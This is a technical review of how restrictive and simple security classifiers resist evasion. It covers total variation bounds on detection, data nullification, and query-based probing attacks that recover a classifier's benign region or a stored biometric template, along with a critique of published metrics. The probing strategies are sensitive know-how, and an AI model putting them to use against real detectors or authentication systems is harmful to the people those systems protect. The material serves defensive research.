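# Restrictive versus Simple Classifiers: Difficulty of Evasion and Separability from Benign Traffic

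## Defender models, evasion and separability

A security classifier is a program that sorts inputs, such as emails, files, network connections or login attempts, into benign ones, which it lets through, and malicious ones, which it blocks. Operators usually train one on past examples using machine learning, then deploy it against people who keep changing their inputs until something gets in. Most research on the security of these classifiers has focused on making them harder to evade. One popular method is to draw the boundary tightly around known benign data. Sethi, Kantardzic and colleagues (2018) argued in *A Dynamic-Adversarial Mining Approach to the Security of Machine Learning* that this method makes defense harder once an attack gets through, because the attack looks like ordinary traffic and the defender struggles to notice it and retrain the classifier against it.

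Suppose inputs have two measured properties, each on a scale from 0 to 1, and benign inputs are spread evenly over the square where both properties lie between 0.7 and 0.8. One filter accepts only inputs in that square. Another accepts any input whose first property is above 0.5, whatever the second is. An attacker who submits random points gets past the first filter about once in a hundred tries and past the second about half the time. If there are ten properties and the first filter requires all of them to lie between 0.7 and 0.8, the attacker's chance of passing it falls to one in ten billion, while the second filter still accepts half of the random points.

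But every point that passes the square filter falls within the range of real users on both properties, while a random point that passes the threshold filter has a 98% chance of lying outside the benign square. A defender using the threshold filter who notices the attacks can start checking the second property, which alone removes nine in ten of them without rejecting any benign users. A defender using the square filter has no unused property left to check.

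### Models and attackers

The defender model is the deployed classifier, and its acceptance region is the set of inputs it labels benign. A restrictive model's acceptance region closely encloses the benign training data in each feature, or measured property of the input. A simple model uses few features to decide, so its acceptance region is large. Most real classifiers lie between the two.

Restrictive models often come from one-class classifiers, which learn from examples of only one class, here usually the benign class. A two-class classifier learns from both benign and malicious examples and puts its boundary somewhere in the gap between them, which can be very large. Biggio and Roli (2017), in *Wild Patterns*, a survey of attacks on machine learning, note that a learner can assign regions with hardly any training data to either class with almost no increase in training error, and that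 attackers look for these blind spots. However, not all one-class classifiers are restrictive. One with a loose boundary accepts a wide range of traffic, and one trained only on malicious examples accepts everything that doesn't resemble a known attack.

The literature uses "simple" in at least three senses: few features, a linear boundary, or strong regularisation (a penalty during training that keeps the model's weights small). A model can be simple in one sense but not another. An L1 penalty, on the sum of the absolute weights, pushes many weights to exactly zero and leaves a model with few features. An L2 penalty, on the sum of squared weights, tends to spread weight over many features. Both can produce a linear boundary, yet Sethi and colleagues count the L1 version as simple and the L2 version as "robust". Regularisation can also be a security measure. Biggio and Roli cite a proof that,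 for one family of linear classifiers, penalising the weights is equivalent to training against the worst noise of a bounded size. From here on, "simple" refers only to models that use few features.

Evasion means getting a deployed classifier to accept a malicious input as benign. It differs from poisoning, in which the attacker tampers with the training data. Evasion attacks can be targeted or indiscriminate, and much of the later evidence depends on which kind a study simulated. In a targeted attack, the attacker starts from a given malicious sample and disguises it with as few changes as possible. Malware authors face this constraint because the program must still do its damage after every edit. In an indiscriminate attack, any accepted input will do. For example, someone running bots past a check on mouse movements doesn't need to preserve any particular mouse track.

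The usual measure of resistance to a targeted attack is how much the attacker must change, and a model that weighs many features does well on this measure. The size of the acceptance region matters more against an indiscriminate attack. Terminology varies across papers. Biggio and Roli use "targeted" for an attack on particular samples, users or services, and they warn that other researchers use it for an attack that aims at a particular wrong label.

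### What strictness costs

A tight boundary can harm the defender in several ways. The most familiar is false positives, in which benign users are refused because their inputs fall just outside the boundary. Biggio and Roli describe a direct trade-off in which enclosing the benign class more tightly improves security but misclassifies more legitimate samples. The number of additional refusals depends on traffic, so at a million benign messages a day, raising the false positive rate by one percentage point means 10,000 more refusals a day.

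Strictness can also lower accuracy on known attacks. A one-class learner is trained without malicious examples, so it cannot place its boundary where it would best exclude them. In Sethi and colleagues' three comparisons, one-class models were 96.4% to 97.6% accurate on the training data, compared with 100% for two-class models. These figures count both refused benign inputs and accepted malicious ones as errors, so they do not isolate the loss on known attacks. The comparison excluded three other datasets, partly because one-class models fitted them too poorly to be worth deploying.

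Ordinary testing before deployment can detect both of these harms but not inseparability, which arises when successful attacks are so close to benign inputs that no classifier using the same features could tell them apart. A test set of old attacks contains no trace of it. Inseparability is the harm at issue in the trade-off that Sethi and colleagues proposed, and a defender could face it even with a strict model that had no false positives and blocked every known attack.

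Biggio and Roli describe an experiment on a humanoid robot's vision system that shows both false positives and inseparability. The system recognises 28 kinds of household object from features that a deep neural network computes. The researchers added a rule that rejected any image whose features lay far from those of the training images. The rule caused some extra errors when nobody was attacking, and it stopped only small manipulations. Under larger ones, the features of a doctored image became indistinguishable from those of the object it was meant to pass for, although to a person the image still looked nothing like that object. Separability therefore depends on the features used, and a better set can restore it.

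### Measuring separability

There is an exact way to state how well any detector could do. Write P for the distribution of benign inputs over the available features, and Q for the distribution of successful attacks. A detector flags some set A of inputs. Its false-positive rate is P(A), the share of benign inputs that it flags, and its true-positive rate is Q(A), the share of attacks that it flags. The total variation distance between P and Q is the largest gap that any choice of A can produce:

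TV(P, Q) = sup over A of |Q(A) − P(A)| = ½ ∫ |q(x) − p(x)| dx

Here p and q are the two densities. The distance is 0 when the distributions coincide and 1 when they never overlap. Because the definition covers every possible A, it follows at once that

true-positive rate − false-positive rate ≤ TV(P, Q)

for every detector, whatever its algorithm and however much data went into training it. Detectors that flag some inputs with a probability between 0 and 1 obey the same limit.

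At a distance of 0.1 and a false-positive rate of 1%, no detector catches more than 11% of attacks. On a day with 100,000 benign inputs and 1,000 attacks, the defender gets 1,000 false alarms, catches at most 110 attacks, and misses at least 890. The inequality is standard and has uses well outside security. Garland (2026), in *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations*, applies it to software meant to detect machine-written essays. If machine output lies at a distance of 0.05 from the nearest student's writing, and the university requires a false-positive rate of at most 1% for every student, the software can catch at most 6% of machine-written work. *On the Privacy Properties of GAN-generated Samples* (2022) credits the result to the literature on hypothesis testing and adds a geometric interpretation. On a plot of the best achievable true-positive rate against the false-positive rate,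 the tangent to the curve with slope 1 meets the vertical axis at a height equal to the distance.

The limit is often higher than even the best detector can reach. Suppose attacks are 1.2 times as dense as benign inputs over one half of the benign data and 0.8 times as dense over the other half. The distance is again 0.1, but at a 1% false-positive rate the best detector catches only 1.2% of attacks, because attacks are never more than 1.2 times as dense as benign inputs.

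In the two-filter example, random attacks that pass the threshold filter lie at a distance of 0.98 from benign inputs, and those that pass the square filter lie at a distance of 0. These distances depend on how the attacker chooses inputs as well as on the filter. An attacker who crowds all his inputs into one corner of the square, covering a hundredth of its area, is at a distance of 0.99 and easy to spot. The threshold filter also accepts the whole benign square, so an attacker who knows where that square is can pass it while imitating benign inputs perfectly. A stricter filter limits where attacks can land, but experiments are needed to determine whether it makes them inseparable from benign inputs. That depends on how attackers behave and on what they learn about the benign data by getting past the filter, which Sethi and colleagues call adversarial certainty.

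Researchers cannot observe P and Q directly, but they can train a classifier on equal numbers of attacks and benign inputs. Garland notes that the best possible accuracy on such a set is ½(1 + TV), so an actual accuracy of a shows that TV is at least 2a − 1. A classifier that gets 55% right on fresh data therefore indicates a TV of at least 0.1, subject to sampling error. A classifier stuck at 50% proves very little because a better one might exist, so it is much easier to show that attacks are separable than that they are not.

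The limit also applies to one input at a time. Garland cites a result by other researchers that a number of independent samples of the order of 1/TV² is enough to tell two distributions apart reliably, which means about a hundred samples at a distance of 0.1. A defender with a hundred inputs known to come from one source may therefore be able to tell that the source is an attacker without being able to judge any single input. This is much harder in mixed traffic. If attacks make up 5% of the stream, the distance between the stream under attack and the normal stream is 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.005, and the same rule gives about 40,000 samples. Even then, the defender learns that an attack is under way but cannot tell which inputs belong to it.

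### Data nullification and recovery

Kantchelian, Afroz and colleagues (2013), in *Approaches to adversarial drift*, named the extreme case "data nullification". Sethi and Kantardzic (2018), in *Handling Adversarial Concept Drift in Streaming Data*, say it occurs when an attacker has learned enough about the training data to mimic benign samples perfectly. The attacks then overlap the benign data, and the defender cannot repair the classifier using the existing features.

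Retraining fails because the new model is subject to the same total variation limit as the old one. If the total variation distance between successful attacks and benign inputs is 0.1, a new model that blocks 80% of those attacks must also refuse at least 70% of benign users. More training data and a better algorithm do not change this. Defenders need to find new features and collect new data, which Sethi and colleagues describe as slow and expensive. Spam filters faced a similar problem in 2005, when, according to Biggio and Roli, spammers began to put their message inside an attached image, where filters that analysed text could not find it. Defenders responded with signatures of known spam images and software that extracts text from images. Spammers then obscured the images with noise, and defenders moved on to visual features.

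How much this matters depends on whether the defender expects to be attacked again. *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack* (Biggio, Fumera and Roli, 2014) describes the usual course of events as an arms race in which the attacker studies the defences and gets around them, and the designer retrains on the new attacks or adds features that reveal them. It recommends that designers work proactively by simulating attacks before deployment, because this makes each round of the race last longer. According to Sethi and colleagues, prevention aims to lengthen the time until the model fails, while reactive security aims to shorten the time from failure to repair.

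In an invented example, a strict model resists evasion for 90 days and then needs 60 days of work on new features, while a simple model resists for 10 days and then needs one day of retraining. Over many rounds, the strict model works 60% of the time and the simple one 91%. A defender who expects a single attack, or who cannot tolerate even one success, would still choose the strict model. Sethi and Kantardzic conclude that, for a defender who expects many attacks, avoiding data nullification is worth making evasion slightly easier.

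Defenders also have to notice evasion before they can repair the classifier. Expert labels for incoming traffic are expensive, so many defenders instead monitor unlabelled inputs for a shift in distribution, which researchers call concept drift. Attacks that share the benign distribution cause little shift, so inseparability delays discovery as well as repair. Research on concept drift and research on adversarial attacks have developed largely separately. *Adversarial Vulnerability Under Temporal Concept Drift* (2026), a study of more than a decade of Android apps, describes the interaction between the two as insufficiently understood.

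The simple model's advantage can also shrink as the defender uses it. When the owner of the threshold filter recovers from an attack by checking the second property, the repaired filter accepts a smaller region, closer to the benign square, so the next successful attack will look more like a real user than the last one.

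## A worked example with binary features

Sethi and colleagues introduce their argument with a small example. Inputs have two binary features, X1 and X2. The training data consist of one benign sample, (1,1), and one malicious sample, (0,0). The defender deploys the rule "accept if X1 = 1 or X2 = 1", which classifies both samples correctly and also accepts benign inputs that differ from the known one in only one feature.

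Three malicious inputs can get past this rule: (1,0), (0,1) and (1,1). If the attacker uses (1,0), the defender can switch to the rule "accept if X2 = 1", which blocks the attack and still accepts the benign sample. If he uses (0,1), the defender can switch to "accept if X1 = 1" with the same result. Using (1,1) achieves data nullification, because this input is identical to the benign sample and no rule can block one without rejecting the other. If the attacker picks one of the three inputs at random, the defender can recover from two attacks in three.

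The defender can recover only because the attacker doesn't know which accepted input is the benign one. Sethi and colleagues call this adversarial uncertainty and say it arises because the attacker lacks the original training data. Its opposite, adversarial certainty, is 1/3 in this example.

Each repair leaves fewer inputs that get past the classifier. Once the defender has switched to "X2 = 1", only (0,1) and (1,1) get through, so the next random evasion copies the benign sample half the time. If it doesn't, the defender has to require both features, and then only (1,1) gets through. So the attacker is equally likely to copy the benign sample on the first, second or third successful attack.

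### Five rules for ten features

The same set-up extends to N binary features, with a benign sample that is all 1s and a malicious sample that is all 0s. Each feature alone separates the two samples, so many rules make no errors on the training data. Sethi and colleagues compare five of them against an attacker who tries inputs at random. The evasion probability is the share of all 2^N inputs that the rule accepts. Adversarial certainty is the chance that an accepted input is the benign sample. With ten features there are 1,024 possible inputs, and the five rules compare as follows.

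| Rule | Accepts an input if | Inputs accepted | Evasion probability | Adversarial certainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | one chosen feature is 1 | 512 | 1/2 | 1/512 |
| One-class, benign | all ten features are 1 | 1 | 1/1,024 | 1 |
| One-class, malicious | at least one feature is 1 | 1,023 | 1,023/1,024 | 1/1,023 |
| Majority vote | at least six features are 1 | 386 | 386/1,024 | 1/386 |
| Random subset | five features, drawn at random each time, are all 1 | 32 at a time | 1/32 | 1/32 |

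The one-class rule on benign data is the most restrictive model. To evade it, an attacker has to get all ten features right, and he has then copied the benign sample, which is why Sethi and colleagues object to the rule. They also object to the one-class rule on malicious data, because changing any one feature of the blocked sample evades it, though they suggest that it may suit a defender who faces several unrelated groups of attackers.

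The majority vote stands for an ensemble, a group of models that each use some of the features and decide by voting. The paper gives it an evasion probability of 1/2 and a certainty of 1/2^(N−1), the same as the simple rule, and a footnote gives a derivation for even N. These values are exact only for odd N, when ties are impossible. With ten features, a strict majority rejects the 252 inputs that have exactly five 1s and accepts only 386, or 38%. For even N, the accepted share rises slowly toward 50% as features are added, reaching 46% at N = 100. The error doesn't affect the paper's point that random probing gets past a majority vote nearly as easily as it gets past a single feature.

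Security researchers often recommend such ensembles for their resistance to targeted attacks. An attacker who starts from the all-zero sample must change six features to win a majority, but only one to satisfy the simple rule.

### The same product in every row

The paper doesn't multiply its two columns, but the product turns out to be the same for every rule. A rule that accepts K inputs, including the benign sample, has an evasion probability of K/2^N and a certainty of 1/K, so

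evasion probability × certainty = K/2^N × 1/K = 1/2^N

With ten features, the product is 1/1,024 in every row. It is the chance that one blind probe is accepted and matches the benign sample. Every rule in the table accepts the benign sample, so the product is simply the chance of matching that sample, which doesn't depend on the rule. The identity also holds for the random-subset rule, because the benign sample passes whichever five features the defender draws. With B benign samples, the product becomes B/2^N, provided the rule accepts them all.

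Replacing the simple rule with the strict one therefore removes the 511 evading inputs that the defender could have repaired and leaves the one that he couldn't. Certainty rises from 1/512 to 1 because the other evasions have disappeared, not because copying has become easier. Similarly, when a bank gets better at catching clumsy forgeries, excellent ones make up a larger share of those it misses, even if their number hasn't changed.

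Separability follows the same pattern. If successful attacks are spread evenly over the K accepted inputs, their total variation distance from the benign sample is 1 − 1/K, which is 0.998 for the simple rule and 0 for the strict rule. The average successful attack is harder to tell from benign traffic under the strict rule, but only because that rule rejects the attacks that were easy to tell apart.

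So the table alone can't justify avoiding strict models. Against blind probes, a strict rule produces no more irreparable evasions than a simple one and far fewer reparable ones. The case against strict models needs a further assumption about attackers, such as that they stop searching once a probe gets through, or that they learn from the responses to their probes.

### Stopping at the first success

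An attacker might send random inputs until one gets through, then use that input without searching further. He needs two probes on average against the simple rule, and the input that gets through has a 1 in 512 chance of being a copy of the benign sample. The strict rule raises the average to 1,024 probes, but any input that gets through is a copy. If he keeps probing until he succeeds, every attack on the strict rule ends in an irreparable evasion, so the defender does better with the simple rule whenever a copy does more harm than a reparable evasion.

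Now suppose the attacker has exactly 100 probes and uses every input that gets in. The chance that at least one copies the benign sample is 1 − (1,023/1,024)^100, or 9.3%, under either rule. The simple rule also lets in about 50 other inputs. Those might alert the defender, but repairing the rule doesn't lower the chance of a copy, because the repaired rule still has to accept the benign sample. The alert lowers that chance only if the defender uses it to cut the attacker off, and otherwise the strict rule is plainly better.

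Many real attackers probably have a limited budget and no reason to continue after a success. With 100 probes, such an attacker gets past the strict rule 9.3% of the time, always with a copy of the benign sample. He almost always gets past the simple rule, but with a copy only 0.2% of the time. The better rule depends on how much the defender loses from each kind of evasion. If a reparable evasion causes a loss of 1 unit, covering the repair and the damage done before it, and a copy causes a loss of c units, covering the search for new features and the collection of new data, the expected loss is 0.093c under the strict rule and 0.998 + 0.002c under the simple rule. The simple rule has the lower expected loss when c is above about 11.

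The comparison also changes when attackers arrive one after another and the defender repairs the rule each time. Suppose each attacker probes blindly until his first success. If the successful attack got any features wrong, the defender starts checking one of them, which halves the number of accepted inputs. A defender who starts with the simple rule makes 7.4 repairs on average before an attack copies the benign sample, while one who starts with the strict rule makes none.

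But the average number of probes before the copy arrives, counted over all the attackers together, is 1,024 under both rules. The simple rule gives the defender a series of reparable attacks before the copy, and whether it also delays the copy depends on what limits the attackers. If there are only five attackers and each stops after one success, the copy will probably never arrive. If an endless supply of attackers sends probes at a steady rate, the copy arrives as soon as it would have under the strict rule, and the defender suffers about seven extra breaches before then.

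### Learning from accept and refuse

A blind attacker ignores the classifier's answers, each of which narrows down what the rule could be. Research on attackers who use these answers goes back at least to Lowd and Meek's *Adversarial Learning*, which gives efficient methods for reverse engineering linear classifiers with continuous or Boolean (true-or-false) features. *Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers* (2010) extends the work to classifiers whose accepted or refused inputs form a convex set, meaning that a straight line between any two points in the set stays inside it. The number of queries needed grows only polynomially with the number of features. The attacker in this paper knows how inputs are represented and can submit any point, which the paper acknowledges may not be realistic in every setting.

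For the ten-feature rules, the attacker only needs to change features and watch the result. Suppose he has found an input that passes the simple rule. He changes each feature in turn, restoring it before trying the next. One change gets the input refused, which reveals the feature that the rule checks and its benign value. The other nine changes make no difference. After ten probes he still faces the same 512 accepted inputs, and further probing won't help him choose among them.

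The majority vote reveals much more to an attacker. He again starts from an input that passes, but this time he keeps each change and moves on to the next feature until an input is refused. The last input to pass must have had exactly six 1s, the minimum needed to pass. He returns to that input and changes each feature on its own. If the input is then refused, the feature already had its benign value, and if it still passes, the benign value is the other one. This gives him the whole benign sample. The procedure takes at most 18 probes, and finding the first accepted input takes fewer than three on average.

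*Exploit the Leak* (Durbet, Thiry-Atighehchi and colleagues, 2023) gives general query counts for this kind of attack on biometric systems, which compare a fresh fingerprint or face scan with a stored one. In its model, the system stores a sample of n binary features, accepts any input that differs from it in at most ε places, and answers only yes or no. A systematic search needs at most about 2^(n−ε) queries to find an accepted input, and then at most n + 2ε more to recover the stored sample exactly. The majority vote is the case n = 10 and ε = 4, so the two stages take at most 64 and 18 queries. Under the strict rule, ε is 0 and the search can take all 1,024 queries.

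This reverses the ranking in the table. Although the majority vote accepts 386 inputs, an attacker who learns from each response will usually have a perfect copy of the benign sample after about 20 probes, far sooner than under the strict rule. Accepting more inputs doesn't protect the benign sample if the accepted region is centred on it, because the attacker can find the centre by finding the region's edges.

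Sethi and colleagues reach a similar conclusion by a different argument. Their defender accepts inputs if X1 > 0.5 or X2 > 0.5. Benign inputs exceed 0.5 on both features, so they occupy only one of the three accepted quadrants. The attacker uses the answers to his probes to train a separate model on each feature, then keeps only the inputs that both models consider benign, which leads him directly to the benign quadrant. Sethi and colleagues accept that this undermines the low certainty they assign to the majority vote in their table, and they group such ensembles with one-class models as designs that reveal too much to a patient attacker.

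Randomness doesn't hide much either, because the attacker can average out the noise by submitting the same input repeatedly. Under the random-subset rule, an input with nine 1s passes half the time, while the benign sample always passes. A random input that has passed once is a copy of the benign sample with probability 1/32. If the attacker keeps resubmitting it and it passes five times in a row, the probability rises to about 75%.

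The certainty column in the table shows only what the attacker knows at his first success, so it is a poor guide to what he will eventually learn. How much more he can learn depends on how much of the benign data the rule uses. Sethi and colleagues' main argument against strict and ensemble models is that the more information a defender builds into a model, the more an attacker can extract by probing it. Probing the simple rule can't reveal nine of the ten benign values, because the rule doesn't use them.

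### From binary to continuous features

Binary features make evasion look easier than it is in one respect. Each feature has only one alternative to its malicious value, so an attacker who flips every feature of a blocked all-zero sample reaches the benign sample in one step, whatever rule the classifier uses. With continuous features, knowing what malicious inputs look like doesn't reveal where the benign ones are.

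Zhao, Asghar and Kaafar (2020), in *On the Resilience of Biometric Authentication Systems against Random Inputs*, work out the continuous version of the evasion probability. If every feature runs from 0 to 1, the chance that a random input is accepted equals the volume of the acceptance region. That volume can be large even when a classifier makes no mistakes on its test data. In their example, all the target user's samples lie above 0.5 on one feature and everyone else's lie below it. A boundary at 0.5 makes no errors on these samples but accepts half of all random inputs. One biometric system that they rebuilt wrongly accepted 3% of other people's samples but 78% of random inputs.

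A tight box around the benign data is far smaller. If the data cover at most a fraction c of each feature's range, the box's volume is at most c^n for n features. For face recognition data with 512 features, Zhao and colleagues estimated that a user's own samples cover an average volume of about 6 × 10^−98, which is far too small to find by blind probing.

A more modest strict filter might have ten features and accept a range of width 0.2 in each. Its volume is 0.2^10, so about one random probe in ten million is accepted. That one success gives the attacker a point inside all ten ranges. He can then find each end of a range by bisection, holding the other nine features fixed and repeatedly testing the value halfway between one that passes and one that doesn't. Ten steps locate an end to within 0.001, so finding all twenty ends takes about 200 probes, compared with about ten million for the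 first success.

Rahimi, Osadchy and Dunkelman (2026), in *How Much Feedback Is Needed to Break Template Protection?*, report the same pattern for face recognition systems that answer only yes or no. They report that the first acceptance takes on average 1/(false match rate) attempts, and that the number of further queries grows only in proportion to the number of features. An attacker who knows the ten ranges still doesn't fully know the benign data. If benign inputs cluster near the middle of each range, inputs that he spreads evenly between the ends will look different from them.

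A filter that only requires the first feature to be above 0.5 admits half of all random probes, and an attacker can locate the threshold with another ten. He can then move each of the other nine features from 0 to 1 without changing the filter's answer. If benign inputs occupy a range of width 0.2 in each of those nine features, a random guess has about one chance in two million of falling within all nine ranges, and the filter's answers barely improve those odds.

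## Restrictive and broader models under probing attacks

Sethi and colleagues followed their binary example with experiments in which a simulated attacker probes a deployed black-box classifier and then floods it with attack samples. The attacker knows the number, type and range of the features, and he can submit any input and see whether the classifier accepts it. He doesn't know the type of classifier or its training data.

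The experiments used five datasets, with every feature scaled from 0 to 1. One is synthetic and has 500 samples with ten features. Its benign values cluster around 0.75 on each feature and its malicious values around 0.25, both with a standard deviation of 0.05. Two are security datasets. One has 1,886 recordings of mouse movements by humans and bots, with 26 features, and the other has 11,055 web pages, some of them phishing pages, with 46 features. The last two datasets each contain a pair of digits, one treated as benign and the other as malicious, with 16 features. Sethi and colleagues ran each experiment 30 times and reported averages without a measure of spread.

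*'Security Theater'* (Sethi, Kantardzic and Ryu, 2017) describes an early version of the attack, called anchor points, and *Data Driven Exploratory Attacks on Black Box Classifiers in Adversarial Domains* (Sethi and Kantardzic, 2017) gives the settings. The attacker starts from one accepted input, the seed, which he can find by trying random points. He then sends 1,000 probes, each made by adding random noise to every feature of an input that has already passed, and keeps the probes that pass. The noise is larger when many probes are passing and smaller when few are. Finally, he generates 2,000 attack samples, each by picking two of the inputs he kept, adding a little noise to both and taking a random point on the line between them. He sends these samples without testing them first.

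This attack is indiscriminate because its samples don't have to do any damage once the classifier accepts them. It is also very effective against ordinary classifiers. In Sethi and Kantardzic's 2017 tests on ten public datasets, linear classifiers accepted 97.7% of the attack samples on average. For every dataset, finding a seed took an average of about 50 random probes or fewer. Models trained by a commercial Google service on three security datasets accepted at least 99% of the attack samples.

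### Three measures

The effective attack rate (EAR) is the share of attack samples that the defender model accepts. It shows how easy evasion is but not what the defender can do afterwards, so Sethi and colleagues add two measures of how closely the attacks resemble benign data.

To measure data leakage, they train a separate one-class support vector machine (SVM), which draws a boundary around the benign samples, and report how many attack samples fall inside it. The SVM's settings leave at most about a tenth of the training samples outside the boundary.

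For adversarial margin density (AMD), they train an ensemble of 50 linear classifiers on the original benign and malicious data, giving each classifier a random half of the features. AMD is the share of successful attack samples on which this ensemble is strongly divided:

AMD = (1/n) × Σ S(x), summed over the n attack samples that the defender model accepts

S(x) = 1 if |b(x) − m(x)| ≤ 0.5, and 0 otherwise

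Here b(x) and m(x) are the fractions of the 50 classifiers that vote "benign" and "malicious". They add up to 1, so a sample counts as divided when between 13 and 37 of the classifiers vote benign. Sethi and colleagues reason that an attacker who has matched only some of the benign features will pass the classifiers that rely on those features and fail the others. They therefore interpret a high AMD as a sign that the attacker is still uncertain about the benign data, and that the defender can detect the attacks and retrain against them.

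AMD has a direct connection to total variation distance. A defender could use the ensemble as a detector by flagging every input that divides it. This detector's true-positive rate on successful attacks is the AMD, and its false-positive rate is the share of benign inputs that also divide the ensemble. The distance between successful attacks and benign inputs is therefore at least

AMD − share of benign inputs that divide the ensemble

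A high AMD shows that attacks are separable, provided that benign inputs rarely divide the ensemble, but a low AMD shows only that this detector doesn't work. Sethi and colleagues don't report how often benign inputs divide the ensemble. This omission matters most for the phishing data, where an ensemble of this kind had a training accuracy of only 93.1%.

### One-class against two-class models

Sethi and colleagues compared a one-class model with a two-class linear model on three datasets, including a two-feature version of the synthetic dataset.

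| Data | Defender model | Training accuracy | EAR | Data leakage | AMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, 2 features | One-class | 97.4% | 0.56 | 0.67 | 0 |
| Synthetic, 2 features | Two-class | 100% | 0.89 | 0 | 0.85 |
| Synthetic, 10 features | One-class | 97.6% | 0.04 | 0.67 | 0 |
| Synthetic, 10 features | Two-class | 100% | 0.99 | 0.10 | 0.28 |
| Mouse movements | One-class | 96.4% | 0.88 | 0.23 | 0 |
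| Mouse movements | Two-class | 100% | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.14 |

The two-class model has an L2 penalty and uses all the features, so it isn't a simple model. The experiment compares a tight boundary with a loose one and doesn't show what happens when a model uses fewer features.

On average, the one-class models had an EAR 0.46 lower than the two-class models and leakage 0.49 higher, which looks like the predicted trade-off. Most of the average difference, however, comes from the synthetic data with ten features. On mouse movements, the only real data, the one-class model achieved little, accepting 88% of the attack samples compared with 99% for the two-class model.

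Even there, the low EAR of 0.04 is probably due in large part to the attacker's settings. When generating attack samples, he adds noise to each feature with a standard deviation of 0.1, twice the spread of the benign values. After he combines two noisy points, a sample has typically moved about 0.12 in two dimensions and 0.26 in ten. About 90% of benign samples lie within 0.11 of their centre in two dimensions and within 0.20 in ten. Scaling the data from 0 to 1 may have widened the benign cluster by about a quarter, but in ten dimensions the noise would still move most samples out of the region he has found. An attacker who saw nearly all his probes refused could add less noise. In Sethi and Kantardzic's 2017 tests, the EAR fell on all three datasets where they tried larger noise, which supports this explanation.

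EAR also leaves out the hardest part of attacking a strict model, finding the seed. A region that just encloses the ten-feature benign cluster fills roughly a millionth of the space, so an attacker trying random points would need about a million probes to find one that passes. Sethi and colleagues don't say how their attacker obtained a seed, and they count his 1,000 probes only after he has one. The experiment therefore underestimates the strict model's resistance to an attacker who has no benign example, and probably overestimates its resistance to one who has an example and is willing to adjust his step size.

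### Problems with the leakage figures

The model that measures leakage is a one-class SVM trained on benign samples, with the same settings that Sethi and colleagues give for their one-class defender. If the two models are the same, every attack sample that gets past the defender falls inside the leakage boundary by definition, so high leakage for the one-class defender is partly built into the measurement.

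The reported figures don't fit this either. If the models are identical, leakage should equal the EAR when measured over all attack samples, or 1 when measured over only the successful ones. In the table, however, a leakage of 0.67 appears with EARs of 0.56 and 0.04, and a leakage of 0.23 with an EAR of 0.88. With ten synthetic features, the defender rejected 96% of the attack samples, yet two-thirds of the samples (either all of them or only the successful ones) fell inside a boundary with apparently the same settings. For mouse movements, leakage was lower than the EAR.

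Sethi and colleagues don't explain these differences. They state the one-class defender's settings only for an illustration with two features, so the defenders in the table may have used different settings. In all three comparisons, attacks on the one-class model landed inside the benign boundary more often than attacks on the two-class model. This pattern is plausible because a tighter region leaves attacks fewer other places to land, but the exact leakage values are hard to rely on until someone reruns the experiment.

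### What an AMD of 0 means

Sethi and colleagues attribute the AMD of 0 for every one-class model to the attacker's increased confidence about where the training data lie. On the synthetic data, however, the AMD would have been 0 whatever the attacker did. Each classifier in the ensemble uses five of the ten features and puts its boundary about halfway between the two classes, so it votes malicious only if a sample averages less than about 0.5 on those five features. A sample within 0.2 of the benign centre averages at least 0.66 on any five features, so all 50 classifiers vote benign on every input that a tight boundary accepts. An acceptance region with twice the radius, and about a thousand times the volume, would have produced the same AMD.

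AMD measures agreement among classifiers, not closeness to benign data. A sample with the value 1 on all ten features would also get 50 benign votes, although it lies five standard deviations from the benign average on every feature. A defender could block it with an upper limit on any one feature.

The gap can be large even with two features. Suppose successful attacks are spread evenly over the quadrant where both features are above 0.5. Their AMD is 0, because classifiers that use either feature accept them. But about 84% of the attacks and about 9% of benign inputs lie more than two standard deviations from the benign average on at least one feature. The total variation distance between attacks and benign inputs is therefore at least 0.75, and a defender who retrained on these attacks could block most of them.

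AMD can also be 0 for the opposite reason, because its formula uses the absolute difference between the vote shares. If a simple model checks only one of the ten synthetic features, an attacker could match that feature and leave the other nine at typical malicious values. All 50 classifiers in the ensemble would then vote malicious, so the AMD would be 0 even though the attack is very easy to recognise.

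In the mouse-movement data, the ensemble mostly agreed on successful attacks even though they were not close to benign traffic. For the two-class model, only 14% of successful attacks divided the ensemble, while 99% of attacks lay outside the benign boundary used to measure leakage. For the one-class model, AMD was 0 and leakage was 0.23. Even if all the refused samples were outside that boundary, about three-quarters of the successful ones must have been outside it too. The boundary excludes at most about a tenth of the benign training samples, so the distance would be at least about 0.64. The leakage values are doubtful, but if they are right, most attacks that beat the strict one-class model on the only real dataset were separable from benign traffic.

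Other research on attack detection also treats uncertainty and closeness as separate signals. *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts* (2017), a study of image classifiers, reports that attack samples are likely to lie in regions of higher uncertainty, lower density of normal data, or both. *Closeness and Uncertainty Aware Adversarial Examples Detection in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2020) reports that closeness to the typical data of the predicted class works better than uncertainty when an attack leaves the classifier confident. It recommends combining several measures, since none worked well in every condition. If an attacker escapes an uncertainty-based monitor by bringing AMD down to 0, the defender can still try one based on closeness.

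### Simple models and ensembles

Sethi and colleagues also tested whether an ensemble is harder to evade than a simple model. The simple model was a single linear classifier with an L1 penalty, and the ensemble combined 50 such classifiers, each using a random half of the features. The average difference in EAR across all five datasets was 0.01. They attribute this to the two designs accepting regions of similar size.

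Sethi and Kantardzic's 2017 tests offer a broader comparison that includes single decision trees and random forests of 50 trees. Averaged over ten datasets, the single trees accepted 83% of attack samples and the forests 90%. Most of the difference comes from Spambase, a collection of spam and legitimate emails, on which the single tree accepted 8% and the forest 99%. Without it, the averages are 91% for single trees and 88% for forests. These tests also give little reason to expect an ensemble to stop an indiscriminate attacker.

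The Spambase result is an exception to the idea that simple models are easy to evade. Sethi and Kantardzic explain that the tree relied on a few features, while the attacker changed all 57 without knowing which ones mattered. They also note that most features in this dataset have heavy-tailed distributions, for which evenly spread random probes are poorly suited. If a tree accepts only a narrow range of values on its few features, random noise can easily push a sample out of that range, so a model can use few features and still have a small acceptance region.

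Studies that favour ensembles usually assume an attacker who doesn't probe the ensemble directly. *Omni* (Shu, Xia and colleagues, 2020) combines models whose settings differ greatly from those of the attacker's expected target. It reports promising results against five standard attacks on five security datasets, but its attacker, who has full knowledge of the target model, doesn't adapt to the defence. It also cites earlier work in which attackers easily evaded tree ensembles using only the ensembles' decisions, and other work in which an adaptive attacker beat a combination of weak defences. Ensembles can therefore help against disguises prepared for another model, even if they are not much harder to evade by direct probing.

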